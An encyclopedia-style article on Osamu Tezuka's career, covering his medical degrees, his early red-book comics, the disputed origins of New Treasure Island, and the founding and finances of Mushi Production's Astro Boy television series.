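# The career of Osamu Tezuka, from medical student to "god of manga"

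## Medical training and the move into comics, 1945–1961

Osamu Tezuka (1928–1989) was a Japanese comics artist and animator. He trained as a doctor in Osaka, though reference works disagree about his medical degrees. He became Japan's best-known author of manga (the Japanese word for comics), and in 1961 he started the studio that made the *Astro Boy* television series. Admirers call him the "god of manga" and credit him with creating the modern Japanese story comic and founding Japanese television animation, while critics blame him for the animation's low budgets.

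### The medical course at Osaka

Tezuka entered medical training at Osaka in 1945, aged sixteen. In middle school he had nearly lost both arms to an infection, and the doctor who saved them made him want to do the same for other people, according to Google Arts & Culture's *TEZUKA Osamu Manga Museum*, an online exhibit about the museum in his home town of Takarazuka. Red Circle Authors' *In the 1940s studying medicine exempted individuals in Japan from being drafted* notes that medical students also did not have to serve as soldiers during the war, though nothing shows that Tezuka chose medicine for that reason.

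Accounts differ on which medical school Tezuka attended. Captions in Tezuka Productions' *Photo Album*, published by the company that manages his work, place him in the "Faculty of Medicine" of Osaka University. JPTCA's *TEZUKA Osamu*, a short biography from a Japanese public-art organisation, gives his school as the "Attached Medical Department" of the then Osaka Imperial University. The second account is correct, because the museum exhibit describes his department as a temporary wartime body, set up to relieve a shortage of army surgeons and of doctors in occupied lands. This fits an attached college running beside the main medical faculty, which was permanent. Translation probably caused much of the confusion, since "department", "faculty" and "college" are all used in English for the same course.

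The attached college was still a route to a full licence. Tezuka Productions gives 24 March as the day Tezuka graduated and 16 July as the day he passed the national examination for medical practitioners. He graduated in 1951, and the museum exhibit dates the qualification to 1952, so almost sixteen months separate the two. Anecdotes from his student years describe him drawing comics in secret at the back of the lecture room and recruiting nurses at the university hospital as his assistants. The publication dates show that he was working as a professional artist for nearly the whole of the course.

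### What kind of doctor

Tezuka received his doctorate from Nara Medical University eight and a half years after his medical licence. His seventeen-page thesis, *Electron Microscope Study on Membrane Structure of Atypical Spermatids*, appeared in a Nara medical journal in October 1960. He studied the mud snail *Cipangopaludina malleata*, whose family produces both normal sperm, which fertilise eggs, and atypical sperm, which do not. He examined thin slices of developing atypical sperm cells under an electron microscope and described the membranes around the small working parts inside them.

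The findings are ordinary cell biology. Tezuka reported pores in the walls of the Golgi complex, the stack of flattened sacs that packages a cell's products, and calculated that the walls were 35 ångströms (3.5 millionths of a millimetre) thick. He observed mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, gathering along the growing filaments of the tail and merging into one long mass. He also suggested that the smooth endoplasmic reticulum, a network of internal membranes, works as a conductor within the cell.

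Sources differ even on the date of this degree. The certificate, in Google Arts & Culture's *Doctor degree certificate obtained from Nara Medical University*, is dated 19 January 1961, and Tezuka Productions' *History* gives the same date. The library record of the thesis gives 7 February. The certificate is the better authority, and the later date may only be the award's registration date.

Tezuka qualified as a physician by passing the state examination in 1952. In 1961 Nara Medical University gave him a research doctorate in medicine, which was awarded for a thesis and is closer to a Ph.D. Some reference books label this degree misleadingly. The encyclopedia.com entry *Tezuka, Osamu* lists it as "Nara Medical University, M.D., 1961", which suggests to an American reader that he became a physician at thirty-two, after fifteen years in comics. A second entry on the same site, *Tezuka, Osamu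 1928-1989*, describes him as "licensed in 1960", which is hard to reconcile with the examination date and may come from the year of the thesis.

Sources that mention the subject agree that Tezuka never practised medicine. Al-Jamie, in *Samurai #5*, calls him a medical doctor who never practised, and The Japan Times says the same in its notice of an exhibition at Osaka University's museum. The newspaper's science columnist is slightly more careful in *My seminal link with manga god Osamu Tezuka* (2012), describing it as a common belief. None of these writers cites an employment record, and all of them wrote long after the event. Still, the official chronology, which is detailed enough to include fancy-dress parties, lists no hospital post or medical practice. Tezuka was a licensed physician with a research doctorate who, as far as anyone has shown, never worked as a doctor outside his training.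 He used his medical knowledge in the 1970s in *Black Jack*, a comic about an unlicensed surgeon.

### A newspaper strip and the red books

Tezuka began his professional career at seventeen, within a year of entering medical training. *Diary of Ma-chan* first appeared on 4 January 1946 in the Osaka edition of *Shokokumin Shimbun*, a children's newspaper from the Mainichi company. Each instalment had four panels, which introduced a situation, developed it, added a twist and ended it. The hero is a naughty preschool boy in American-occupied Japan who would rather learn his ABC from the soldiers than the Japanese syllables from his father. Tezuka Productions counts 73 strips up to 31 March. The newspaper had hired Tezuka for one month and extended the contract to three. A maker of wooden toys also released Ma-chan dolls.

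This strip was his debut, though many short accounts begin with his first book, *New Treasure Island*, which came out in January 1947. He drew it with Shichima Sakai, an older Osaka artist. Between the two he had sold strips to other newspapers and to *Hello Manga*, a magazine that Sakai ran. Tezuka redrew the Ma-chan strips for a book that came out only in July 1947. The Comics Journal's *Tezuka Osamu and American Comics* describes its odd cover, on which the boy now has four-fingered hands and Mickey Mouse gloves and sits in the arms of an American soldier.

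*New Treasure Island* was an *akahon*, or "red book", a type of cheap comic named after its cover. Respectable publishers avoided akahon, and small firms sold them through street stalls, toy shops, sweet shops and bookshops. The Comics Journal's *The Bottom of a Bottomless Barrel* describes three booklets from the lower end of the trade, which were priced at 5 yen each and didn't name a publisher. Other akahon named one, but it might be fictitious. Wartime controls had reduced the trade, but it revived quickly after 1945.

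The great advantage of the red books for a young artist was their length. Most were thin, but some publishers also produced hardbacks of more than a hundred pages, as Iwashita (2026) explains in *CCAD Exhibition Catalog MANGA Beyond the Mainstream*. That was enough for a plot, whereas a four-panel strip has room for only one joke. The Japanese term for such a long comic is "story manga". A reader of the period, whose memories appear in The Comics Journal's *What Was Alternative Manga?*, found that other Osaka artists moved from one laugh to the next while Tezuka "was interested in the story itself". This is one admirer's recollection and leaves open whether Tezuka was the first to work this way, but it does show that a reader could notice the difference at the time. Tezuka kept producing these books through his student years, including the science-fiction story *Metropolis* in 1949.

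### From whole books to monthly serials

The akahon boom began to fade around 1950, and by then Tezuka was starting to publish in the national magazines, most of them edited in Tokyo. His first magazine serial, *Strange Travel of Dr. Tiger*, started in April 1950. That spring he also visited the offices of Gakudosha, publisher of the monthly *Manga Shonen*, with the manuscript of a long akahon about a lion. The chief editor, Kenichi Kato, happened to read it and wanted it for the magazine, so Tezuka hurriedly rewrote it as a serial. The serial, *Jungle Emperor*, known in English as *Kimba the White Lion*, ran from November 1950 to 1954.

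The rewriting was necessary because a serial had to be split into short installments. In a book, Tezuka could spend ten pages on a chase before showing why it mattered. A general children's monthly at the start of the 1950s also carried prose fiction and illustrated tales, and it gave a comic only a few pages an issue. Each installment had to make sense to a child who had last seen the story four weeks earlier. The artist also had to begin publishing before the ending was on paper.

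The *Astro Boy* comic came about because Tezuka was writing a serial and could respond to readers' letters, which a finished book would not have allowed. In April 1951, a month after he graduated, he began *Captain Atom* in the monthly *Shonen*. The serial did only moderately well, but boys wrote in about one of its supporting characters, a robot boy called Atom. Tezuka's editor proposed a series in which the robot would be the hero and have human feelings. *Tetsuwan Atom* ("Mighty Atom"), known to English readers as *Astro Boy*, started in 1952 and ran until 1968.

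By the mid-1950s, the magazines could also offer stories of roughly the old length. Publishers competed for children by including free gifts in each issue, and around this time they replaced toys with separate booklets. A comic with only a few pages in the magazine could continue in the booklet, and Iwashita connects this extra room with more dynamic and dramatic storytelling. Tezuka supplied complete stories for the booklets while continuing his serials, and according to Google Arts & Culture he hardly stopped to sleep. His serials included *Jungle Emperor*, *Astro Boy* and, from 1953, *Princess Knight*, an adventure story for the girls' magazine *Shojo Club*.

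Tezuka's habit of reusing characters suited this workload. He treated them as a company of actors, casting them in different parts from one comic to the next. In the early 1950s he compiled a directory of them, with their past roles and the fees they had supposedly earned. The idea of a company owed something to the Takarazuka Revue, the all-female musical theatre of his home town, and to his own time in student drama. Reusing characters also let him start a new serial with faces readers already knew.

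A radio version of Tezuka's *Princess Knight* ran from April to September 1955, and in March 1959 the new Fuji television network launched a drama based on *Astro Boy*, four years before the animated series. His medical training had a less visible influence on this part of his career, but one of the two works that won him the third Shogakukan Manga Award in the late 1950s was *Manga Seminar on Biology*.

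### Tokyo, Tokiwaso and the money

In 1950 Tezuka joined the Tokyo Children's Manga Association, a club of professional artists, as its only member from Osaka. He moved to Tokyo in 1952, the year he received his medical licence, and took rooms above a grocer's shop in Yotsuya. In 1953 he moved to Tokiwaso, an apartment building in Toshima ward that later became famous as a place where comics artists developed.

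Tokiwaso's fame rests mostly on the artists who moved in after Tezuka. Hiroo Terada arrived while Tezuka was living there. When Tezuka left for another apartment house in October 1954, he offered his room to Hiroshi Fujimoto and Motoo Abiko, two beginners who worked together under the name Fujiko Fujio. Shotaro Ishinomori, Fujio Akatsuka, Hideko Mizuno and several others followed, and artists who lived elsewhere in Tokyo came to visit. Tezuka, who was already established, had left before most of the group moved in, but he stayed friends with them. He appears with the younger artists in a photograph taken at Tokiwaso in 1956, and he joined a reunion there in 1982, shortly before the building was demolished.

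Tezuka also reached beginners through *Manga Shonen*. The magazine printed comics sent in by readers, and many of these contributors later turned professional. From 1952 to 1954 he wrote an instructional column for it, *Manga Classroom*, which presented drawing comics as a craft that a child could learn.

In March 1954, judging by the order of events in the official chronology, Tezuka's annual income was 2.17 million yen, the highest in the category of painters. The weekly *Shukan Asahi* described him in its 11 April issue as an "unknown" who had made 2 million yen. The word suggests the low standing of comics, since millions of adults could overlook a man whose work their children read every month. His reported income for 1960 was 9.145 million yen, a little over four times as much, and again the highest among painters and manga artists.

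These sums explain why Tezuka did not go back to medicine, but they cannot be the reason he left it. When he passed the licensing examination in July 1952, *Jungle Emperor* and *Astro Boy* were already running in national magazines, and he moved to Tokyo to be near the publishers before anyone listed him as a top earner. The figures don't include a doctor's salary for comparison, but they show that within two years of qualifying he had no financial need of the licence. He seems to have had no financial need of the doctorate either, which Nara awarded him in January 1961. Four months later the press reported that he was the best-paid artist in the country, and in June he spent some of the money on an animation studio.

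## New Treasure Island and Metropolis: did Tezuka create the modern story comic?

Tezuka Productions treats *New Treasure Island*, a red book published in January 1947, as the starting point of post-war manga, and many popular accounts credit Tezuka alone with its film-like storytelling. In *El origen de la imagen del manga contemporáneo*, del Castillo Jiménez (2025) notes that scholars have questioned since at least the 1990s how central he was. *New Treasure Island* had two authors, and they borrowed much of it.

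### How two artists made the book

Tezuka met Shichima Sakai in June 1946 at an Osaka artists' club where beginners showed their work to older professionals. His diary records that he liked Sakai's drawings best and had correctly guessed that Sakai used to work in animation. Tezuka showed him a long comic from his school days. Sakai said that a publisher wanted a long work and suggested that Tezuka draw one based on Sakai's idea. Nippon.com's *Osaka*, a history of the city's comics trade, places the proposal in July, while a sketch of Sakai in Tezuka's diary, dated 20 August, has the note "Asked to do a manga by Mr. Sakai."

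Tezuka then drew a draft on 250 sheets of coarse paper. Sakai cut about 60 of them because he had promised the publisher 190 pages. Ikuei Shuppan published the book on 30 January 1947, according to the *New Treasure Island* page by Tezuka Productions, though the company's Google Arts & Culture entry on the book also gives 1 April.

Few publishers outside Osaka would have taken such a long comic from a beginner. According to a talk in the Nippon Foundation's online library, children's magazines before the war had about 20 pages of comics, and even *Norakuro*, Suiho Tagawa's hugely popular series about a dog in the army, got only eight pages an issue. Newcomers in Tokyo were expected to start as pupils of an established artist or by doing sketches for a publisher. Many Tokyo publishers did not take Tezuka seriously when he showed them *New Treasure Island*. Some of the credit for the long comic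 therefore belongs to the red-book publishers, who had room for it and cared mainly about sales.

The story is a conventional adventure. A boy named Pete finds a treasure map among his dead father's papers and takes it to a friend who is a ship's captain. Pirates under the one-legged Bowarl seize their ship and tie them up. A storm throws everyone into the sea, and Pete, the Captain and a dog drift on a raft to the tropical island on the map. The pirates land too, carry off the Captain and send Pete tumbling towards a waterfall. Baron, a Tarzan under another name, pulls him out and later rescues him from cannibals. The pirates dig up the treasure chest but find it empty, because Baron has moved the contents. Pete dreams of spending the fortune on a zoo where the animals roam free, and the heroes sail home. The usually cited sources are Stevenson's *Treasure Island*, *Robinson Crusoe* and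 the Tarzan films. In *Manga Finds Pirate Gold* (The Comics Journal, 2012), the manga historian Ryan Holmberg adds Edogawa Ranpo's boy-detective stories.

The book's reputation rests on its first two pages. Their four panels show only Pete driving a sports car to the wharf. He comes slightly towards the reader in the first panel and heads away at a sharper angle in the second. In the third he drives straight at the reader, and in the fourth we see him from the side.

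### The case for Tezuka as founder

The best evidence for the founder view comes from artists who read the book as boys. Motoo Abiko described reading it in an autobiographical comic of 1970–72 and again in prose a few years later. Holmberg translates both in The Comics Journal's *Tezuka Osamu Outwits the Phantom Blot* (2013). Abiko was in his second year of middle school in 1947, and the shock of the opening nearly made him black out. He felt as if he were in the car, and called the pages "a movie drawn on paper". He and Hiroshi Fujimoto then copied the whole book by hand. Shotaro Ishinomori wrote in a best-selling manual of 1965 that *New Treasure Island* had led him to become a comics artist. Nippon.com names Kazuo Umezu and Leiji Matsumoto among others whose careers changed course when they first read Tezuka.

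These people went on to draw a large share of Japan's best-known comics. If they learned the craft by copying Tezuka, later story manga descends from him, regardless of who had tried the same techniques before. The effect on the trade was also quick. Small toy companies in Osaka began publishing comics, many by artists in their teens and twenties, and imitators produced large numbers of jungle and island adventures.

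The book is usually said to have sold 400,000 copies, a figure that comes from Tezuka himself. Nippon.com reports that he often claimed more than 400,000, but considers tens of thousands more likely given the shortage of paper and the state of printing. The English version of the official page says the book sold "no more than" 400,000, which is probably a translation error, since the same sentence calls it a best seller. Eike Exner's recent history of manga points out Tezuka's tendency to exaggerate, as Lent (2025) reports in a *Book Review* of it. Tens of thousands would still have been an astonishing sale for a children's comic. The publisher's print orders would settle the number, if anyone has them. The Occupation censors' files might also help, because their notes on other comics sometimes record the size of a first printing.

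Abiko's and Ishinomori's accounts also need to be read with care. Both men were friends of Tezuka from the Tokiwaso circle, and they wrote between eighteen and thirty years after the event. Their accounts are good evidence that the book affected them strongly, but much weaker evidence that nobody had drawn this way before, because boys of that age had little to compare it with. Exner, in a note added to Lent's review, mentions that only a handful of serialised strips ran in Japan between 1942 and 1945, a period that began when Abiko was about eight.

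### What the comics of the 1930s already had

Hirohito Miyamoto of Meiji University re-examined the older comics in *What Did Osamu Tezuka Change in Manga?* (2020), an illustrated essay from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and found that *New Treasure Island* used an old page layout. The book normally stacks three wide frames on a page, as *Norakuro* did, with an occasional larger picture. Some red books of the 1930s had bolder layouts. Kazutoshi Arai's *Dontaro and Sazen* (1934), for example, has irregular frames and is still easy to follow.

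The film-like linking of frames was not new either. In *New Treasure Island*, a character sometimes notices something outside the frame, and the next frame shows it from the character's position, as film editors do to let the audience share a character's view. Miyamoto finds the same technique in Seika Niizeki's *Brave Captain Boy* (1934) and in comics by Noboru Oshiro. Tezuka liked both artists as a boy. For the sense of speed, del Castillo Jiménez points to Sako Shishido's *Speed Taro* (1930–33), which used angles and panels more inventively than Tezuka did but had less influence on later artists.

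The government encouraged science fiction for children. In 1938 the Home Ministry, which handled censorship, issued guidelines on children's reading that banned a huge number of red books and promoted scientific subjects. One result was Oshiro's *Expedition to Mars* (1940), which Tezuka praised highly. Characters who suffer real injuries, another supposed invention of Tezuka's, appear in three *Norakuro* books from 1937 and 1938, when the dog soldier went to war. By 1939 Keizo Shimada was drawing a cat that resembled Felix, and in one episode it met Disney characters. Takashi Haga's *Happy Cubs*, also from 1939, follows young bears as they grow up, a decade before *Jungle Emperor* did something similar with lions.

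These dated, published pages are enough to refute the claim that Tezuka invented the techniques, but they don't show whether anyone had combined those techniques in one long story before 1947. Horbinski (2026), in an interview about the book *Manga's First Century*, argues that 1947 is a poor place to begin because Sakai had worked in the industry before the war and Tezuka had grown up on its products.

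### Two Disney comics

Tezuka and Sakai also had American models. Holmberg compared *New Treasure Island* with two comic books from the publisher Dell and found that the manga contains scenes from both.

The famous drive comes from *Mickey Mouse Outwits the Phantom Blot*, which Floyd Gottfredson drew for newspapers in 1939 and Dell reissued in 1941. Near the end, Mickey races by car to a harbour, where a spy known as the Blot is about to escape by seaplane. By Holmberg's count, three of the four opening panels of *New Treasure Island* derive from this comic, as do nine of the sixteen panels on its first six pages. Most of the material comes from a single two-page spread. Pete has a speedboat instead of Mickey's kind of surfboard, and he leaps for a ship's rope instead of the wheel of a seaplane. He even cups one hand behind him as he runs, as Mickey does. The Japanese artists simplified the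 layout, fitting Gottfredson's irregular pages into the old three-frame pattern.

After the Mickey panels end, panels from *Donald Duck Finds Pirate Gold* (1942) begin. That comic began as *Morgan's Ghost*, a feature-length cartoon that Disney abandoned, leaving some 1,200 storyboard drawings, the sketches in which animators plan a film. The writer Bob Karp turned them into a script, and two Disney animators, Carl Barks and Jack Hannah, drew the comic. It has very little dialogue, and one chase around the ship runs for three pages with hardly a word. According to del Castillo Jiménez, about 45% of the panels in *New Treasure Island* have no dialogue. Abiko felt that he was watching a film partly because *New Treasure Island* used methods that Disney's animators had developed for film.

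Yasushi Watanabe, a historian of Japanese animation, rejected this argument in 2015. Watanabe had collected American comics from Osaka's second-hand shops as a teenager and never saw one from before the end of the war, and so thought it impossible that Tezuka could have had comics from 1941 and 1942. Holmberg (2015) replied in *Gottfredson's Illegitimate Heirs* with what evidence there is:

- Tezuka's diary for 8 August 1946 mentions an afternoon with Sakai and a stack of American comic books.
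- In an essay of 1976 Tezuka recalled that an American soldier had given him a "mountain" of them that spring.
- Film footage from the Occupation shows a soldier sharing a comic with a Japanese boy, and a specialist identified the issue as one from March 1945.

None of this shows that either Disney comic reached Osaka. Holmberg has also seen what remains of Tezuka's collection, and nothing in it appears to date from before 1945. The footage does show that at least one wartime comic reached Japan, contrary to the claim that none could have. The drawings are stronger evidence. One shared pose might be chance, but nine panels, several of them from the same spread, are very hard to explain unless somebody had the comic at hand while drawing. In a separate comparison with *Pirate Gold*, Del Castillo Jiménez noted similar covers and similarly burly, short-legged villains, and called the influence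 highly plausible but unproved.

### Who did what

The cover of the 1947 book credits Sakai with the story and "composition" and Tezuka with the drawing, which leaves the division of work unclear. "Composition" could mean rough thumbnail sketches or a detailed plan of every panel, and "drawing" could mean anything from designing the pictures to inking over someone else's pencils.

Tezuka later claimed credit for most of the work. In a 1984 afterword, he conceded that the original idea was Sakai's but said he had laid out the whole story himself in the 250-page draft. He complained that Sakai had changed lines without asking and pasted a new face over his Tarzan because the old one was too cartoonish. The cuts had also damaged the plot. In the draft, Pete met the dog in a prologue and found at the end that the whole adventure had been a dream, but without the prologue the dog had no reason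 to be in the story.

In his memoir, Tezuka gives Sakai a larger role. Sakai promises to write a draft and make rough drawings, which Tezuka may rearrange as he likes. Tezuka also admits that he could not draw a muscular Tarzan and finally gave up and drew him roughly, which he says is the reason for the pasted face. Tezuka's two accounts do not fit together very well.

Sakai died in 1969 and left much less testimony. Haruo Nishigami, who had talked with him in old age, wrote that Sakai worked out the panels for each scene and then handed the job to Tezuka, adding the cover and frontispiece himself. Tokio Osaka, a colleague of Sakai's, wondered around 1990 why Sakai had not finished the book himself after drawing so much of it. Both men were on Sakai's side, so their accounts need as much caution as Tezuka's.

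Holmberg looks for further evidence in the drawings. In the third panel of the opening, the car comes straight at the reader. This was a stock effect in cartoons of the late 1920s and early 1930s, partly because animators could repeat the same few drawings, and Sakai had used similar effects in an animated film of 1934–35. Tezuka rarely drew movement straight towards the reader in the more than a thousand pages he produced before *New Treasure Island*. Holmberg concludes that Sakai probably designed the panel. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on a single panel, and Tezuka had seen plenty of cartoons. The celebrated spread is fairly clearly a joint work that borrows heavily from Gottfredson, so it cannot support the claim that Tezuka alone brought film technique into comics.

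The 1984 edition does not help settle the matter. Tezuka redrew the book from memory for his complete works, when he was fifty-five and had nearly four decades of practice. He was also a party to the dispute and wanted to correct what he thought Sakai had spoiled. A well-chosen angle in the new pages might date from 1946 or from 1984, and only the first edition can show which. The diary extracts published at the back of the 1984 edition are also weak evidence because Tezuka admitted to editing them, though he said he had removed only personal details. The original draft, with any sketches by Sakai, would be far better evidence. Failing that, Holmberg suggests closely comparing everything the two artists drew in those years.

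### Lost World, Metropolis and Next World

The opening may not have been what most impressed other artists at the time. Holmberg looked through hundreds of red books in the Gordon W. Prange Collection, an archive of Occupation-era publications at the University of Maryland. Imitators seemed to copy the fight on deck, the raft, Bowarl's battle with a shark and the waterfall rescue about as often as the opening drive. Holmberg describes this as browsing, and a systematic count of copied scenes in the same collection would test the impression. Holmberg suspects that the opening owes part of its fame to the 1960s, when gekiga (more realistic comics for older readers) made critics pay special attention to film-like effects. Holmberg thinks Tezuka's characters, use of tragedy and large-scale plots had far more influence on later comics.

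These qualities are easier to see in three science-fiction books he made without Sakai. *Lost World* came out in two volumes in 1948. A stray planet carrying valuable "Energy Stones" approaches the Earth, and a young scientist, a detective, a gang of thieves and a crooked reporter are among those who travel to it. The reporter strands the scientist there with a girl who is half plant. Mii-chan, an intelligent rabbit who helps the others get home, dies at the climax, which shocked young readers. Miyamoto points out that a doctor made the plant girl because he wanted a "bride".

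*Metropolis* followed in 1949. Duke Red, the head of a criminal organisation, forces a scientist to create an artificial human out of synthetic cells. The scientist hides the child, named Michi, and raises Michi as his own until the Duke's men find him. Michi, who knows nothing of this, goes looking for parents with the help of a detective and his nephew. When the truth comes out, Michi leads the Duke's robot slaves in a revolt against humans, and dies when the radiation that sustains the synthetic cells stops.

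Tezuka took the idea from an illustrated article about Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*. He had not seen the film, according to *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*. Many of his larger panels nevertheless look like wide shots from a film, with figures close to the reader and crowded streets or halls stretching away behind them. He also refers to Disney, this time openly as a joke, by giving the city a plague of mice of the species "Mickeymousis Waltdisneynis".

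The more important difference from *New Treasure Island* is the main character. Pete wants treasure, and nothing that happens to him changes who he is. Michi's story depends on a secret that the reader knows long before Michi does, which makes an ordinary search for parents painful to follow. Michi also has a switch in the throat that changes the child's sex, and in one violent scene the Duke forces his hand down to reach it. Miyamoto counts this among several scenes in the early books that hint at sexual desire, a subject extremely rare in children's comics before Tezuka. The sexual meaning is an interpretation, but the scene would seem out of place in an earlier children's comic such as *Norakuro*.

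*Next World* (1951) has the most complicated plot of the three. Two power blocs are in a cold war while a non-human race plans to leave the Earth, which lies in the path of a cloud of poison gas. Several leading characters pursue their own aims in separate plotlines that run side by side and keep crossing. These crossing plotlines are Miyamoto's main example of what Tezuka did establish. The book also shows a young man who gradually begins to lose his sanity when his captors keep him in constant light with nothing to do but eat. Tezuka took this psychological interest further in 1953 with a comic version of Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*.

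Horbinski, too, thinks that Tezuka's real innovation was tragedy more than film-like movement. The examples given in the University of California Press's *Q&A with Andrea Horbinski* (2025) are *Crime and Punishment*, *Jungle Emperor* and *The Mysterious Underground Men*, a red book of 1948. Until then, the justification for children's comics had been that they were funny, and in Horbinski's account Tezuka's story manga added tragedy to the humor. Holmberg, who has done more than most to challenge the importance given to *New Treasure Island*, wrote an essay for the English edition of *The Mysterious Underground Men* titled "Osamu Tezuka and the First Story Manga". The critics of the founding legend therefore still credit Tezuka with a large part in the development of the story comic, but for the books he made after he and Sakai parted.

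Miyamoto claims that interwoven plots and characters with troubled minds were extremely rare before Tezuka, which is harder to prove than the existence of an earlier example. A few forgotten comics from the 1930s could weaken the claim. They would most likely be found among the cheap red books, many of which the Home Ministry banned in 1938.

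## Mushi Production and Astro Boy: founder of television animation or cause of its low budgets?

On his trip to Tokyo in August 1947, Tezuka showed publishers *New Treasure Island* and also asked an animation studio for a job. Its head, Iwao Ashida, turned him down because his style suited comics better. The story comes from *The History of Mushi Pro*, a series of articles on the animation blog Animétudes. The series draws on staff memoirs and on the historian Nobuyuki Tsugata. Tezuka had to wait about ten years for another chance.

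### From Toei to a studio at home

The chance came from Toei Doga, the animation arm of the film company Toei, which was planning a feature based on a Chinese classic about a monkey king. A young producer, Daisaku Shirakawa, suggested using Tezuka's comic version of the tale. Tezuka accepted in 1958, according to Google Arts & Culture's *Tezuka Osamu the Dawn of TV animation*.

Tezuka drew storyboards of the film's main scenes before anyone wrote a script. He probably took the idea from Disney, and by his own count he filled about 500 pages. He was drawing several serials at the time, so he often sent his assistant Sadao Tsukioka and his friend Shotaro Ishinomori to Toei in his place. Toei found the storyboards unusable as they stood. A screenwriter turned them into a script, and the animators reworked Tezuka's character designs. Tezuka also wanted a female character to die at the end, but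 Shirakawa and the director refused. Toei released the film, known in English as *Alakazam the Great*, in August 1960. Tezuka said that only half of it came from his ideas.

Towards the end of this work, the Toei producer Shirakawa proposed the first plan for an animated *Astro Boy*, a television version of the comic told mostly in still pictures. Tezuka agreed, but Toei rejected the plan. Its creative head reportedly called Shirakawa an idiot, since an animator's job was to make things move.

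By then Tezuka had bought land near Toei and decided to open his own studio. He and four others started work in his house in June 1961. Eiichi Yamamoto came from Otogi Production, a small studio run by the comics artist Ryuichi Yokoyama, and Yusaku Sakamoto was a former Toei animator. More Toei staff followed after the company answered a strike with a lockout. According to *History 1960s*, part of Tezuka Productions' official chronology, the group took the name Mushi Production in January 1962 and moved into a new building that April.

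Tezuka wanted to make art films, and the first, *Tales of a Street Corner*, was ready in October 1962. He supplied the plot and a rough storyboard, working about two hours a day, while Yamamoto and Sakamoto designed the characters and made the storyboard usable. Most of the people and animals in it move smoothly, with a new drawing for every frame or two, but the posters on the wall get only two or three new drawings a second. The studio was using limited animation for artistic effect before it had a weekly deadline.

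### The weekly half-hour

Nobody at the studio believed Tezuka's income from comics could pay for such films for long. In February 1962 Sakamoto suggested a television series based on *Astro Boy*, first to Yamamoto and the animator Gisaburo Sugii and then to Tezuka, who approved at once. They knew from the American cartoons on Japanese television that a series was possible. Tezuka found those cartoons boring and wanted proper stories, which needed half-hour episodes. Kaoru Anami, an executive at the advertising agency Mannensha, then looked for a broadcaster and a sponsor. He preferred *Astro Boy* to another Tezuka comic, *Zero Man*, because it was more popular and would sell more merchandise.

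Fuji Television showed the first episode on 1 January 1963, with the confectioner Meiji as sponsor. The series ran for 193 episodes and ended on 31 December 1966. *History 1960s* gives an average audience of 25% and a peak of 40.3%, while Animétudes gives 40.7% for episode 84, the most popular.

*Astro Boy* was the first animated series on Japanese television to tell a half-hour story every week, in the same format as a live-action drama. Otogi Production's animated series *Instant History* had come out in 1961, and animated commercials were common before that. Three more animated series from two other studios followed *Astro Boy* before the end of 1963. Tezuka has a good claim to have founded the business of weekly television animation, though Sakamoto made the proposal and Anami arranged the sale.

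Film runs at 24 frames a second, so the 20 minutes of animation in a half-hour slot need 28,800 frames. Making a new drawing for every second frame takes 14,400 drawings, and making one for every third frame takes 9,600. Holding an image reduces the number further, because one drawing can fill several seconds while the camera moves across it or a character speaks. The studio also kept a "bank" of cels, the transparent sheets on which animators' drawings are painted. Production assistants sorted and numbered them so that images of Atom flying or running could be reused in later episodes. Kaczorowski (2010), in *The Reciprocal Actions of the Film Works of Osamu Tezuka and Television*, adds that the studio used fewer colours to speed up the painting.

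Others on the staff economized more strictly than Tezuka. Yamamoto recalled that Tezuka used more drawings than planned for the first episode, and that the staff devised most of the savings to make up for it. This fits the 70 or so episodes that Animétudes examined, in which the ones Tezuka directed often have the most movement.

His working method was also too slow for television. He made the first three episodes without a script or storyboard, going straight to animation drawings that, by Yamamoto's account, only he could follow. These episodes took ten, eight and seven weeks. In November 1962, before the series began, Sakamoto and Yamamoto persuaded him to reorganise. Sakamoto became chief director, and Yamamoto ran the writing and directing section. Six directors, including Tezuka, took turns, so each had up to six weeks for an episode while Fuji still received one every week. A director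 worked from the comic, wrote the dialogue into the storyboard and drew most of the key poses. Other animators cleaned these up and drew the stages in between. Tezuka and Sakamoto checked every storyboard, and Tezuka often returned material late, which became a lasting complaint.

The schedule stayed tight. In June 1963 Tezuka gave episode 34 to Studio Zero, a company formed by his friends from Tokiwaso, so his own staff could take a holiday. The characters came out looking wrong, and he never hired Studio Zero again. By early 1965 most of the original team had moved to newer series, and subcontractors were animating about two-thirds of the episodes. Starting with episode 120, the studio reused whole stretches of film. Episode 138, for example, contains footage from nine earlier episodes.

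Toei's animators were scornful of Astro Boy. In a memoir translated by Animétudes, Yasuo Otsuka, one of the best of them, remembered the first episode as "just still frames and repeated sequences". This is unfair to that episode, which opens with a moving background, one of the most laborious effects in hand-drawn animation, but it describes the last two years of the series more accurately.

### The price of an episode

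The best-known accusation against Tezuka came from Hayao Miyazaki, who joined Toei as a young animator in the 1960s and later became Japan's most famous director of animated features. In a 1989 interview after Tezuka's death, quoted in Otaku USA, Miyazaki said that Tezuka had set the price of an episode at 500,000 yen, and that because of this standard "anime production budgets have been low ever since".

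Yusuke Nakagawa, who has written a long history of the industry's first decade, disputes this. Otaku USA reports that he considers the statement "totally false", but in Zoom Japan's interview *Animation's bond with television* he calls the story of the underselling "only half true". The second verdict fits the figures better.

The negotiations took place in autumn 1962. Mannensha first offered about 300,000 yen an episode, which Tezuka refused as far too low. Fuji and Meiji then approached the studio directly and offered 1.2 million yen, roughly double the 450,000 to 600,000 yen that a live-action episode cost. Anami and Tezuka's manager, Yoshiaki Imai, were ready to accept, but Tezuka lowered the price to 550,000 yen.

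Animétudes gives two reasons for this odd decision. Tezuka did not want to embarrass his partners by charging more than a live-action drama cost, and he hoped that a price below cost would keep other studios out of television. Tezuka himself said that the sponsor and the broadcaster had left him no choice. The two accounts cannot both be right if the offer of 1.2 million was real.

The first episode cost 1.3 million yen, the second 900,000, and later ones between 1 and 2 million. These figures are the firmest in the dispute because they come from Hideaki Ito and Kenji Nagao, two researchers who used the studio's archives. The studio's income is much less certain. Shozo Sudo, who worked in the sales department, said that he, Anami and Imai went to Meiji without Tezuka's knowledge and obtained a second contract worth another million yen an episode. The table shows how much difference that contract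 would make.

| Episode | Cost (yen) | Result at 550,000 | Result with the second contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,300,000 | −750,000 | +250,000 |
| Second | 900,000 | −350,000 | +650,000 |
| Later, cheapest | 1,000,000 | −450,000 | +550,000 |
| Later, most expensive | 2,000,000 | −1,450,000 | −450,000 |

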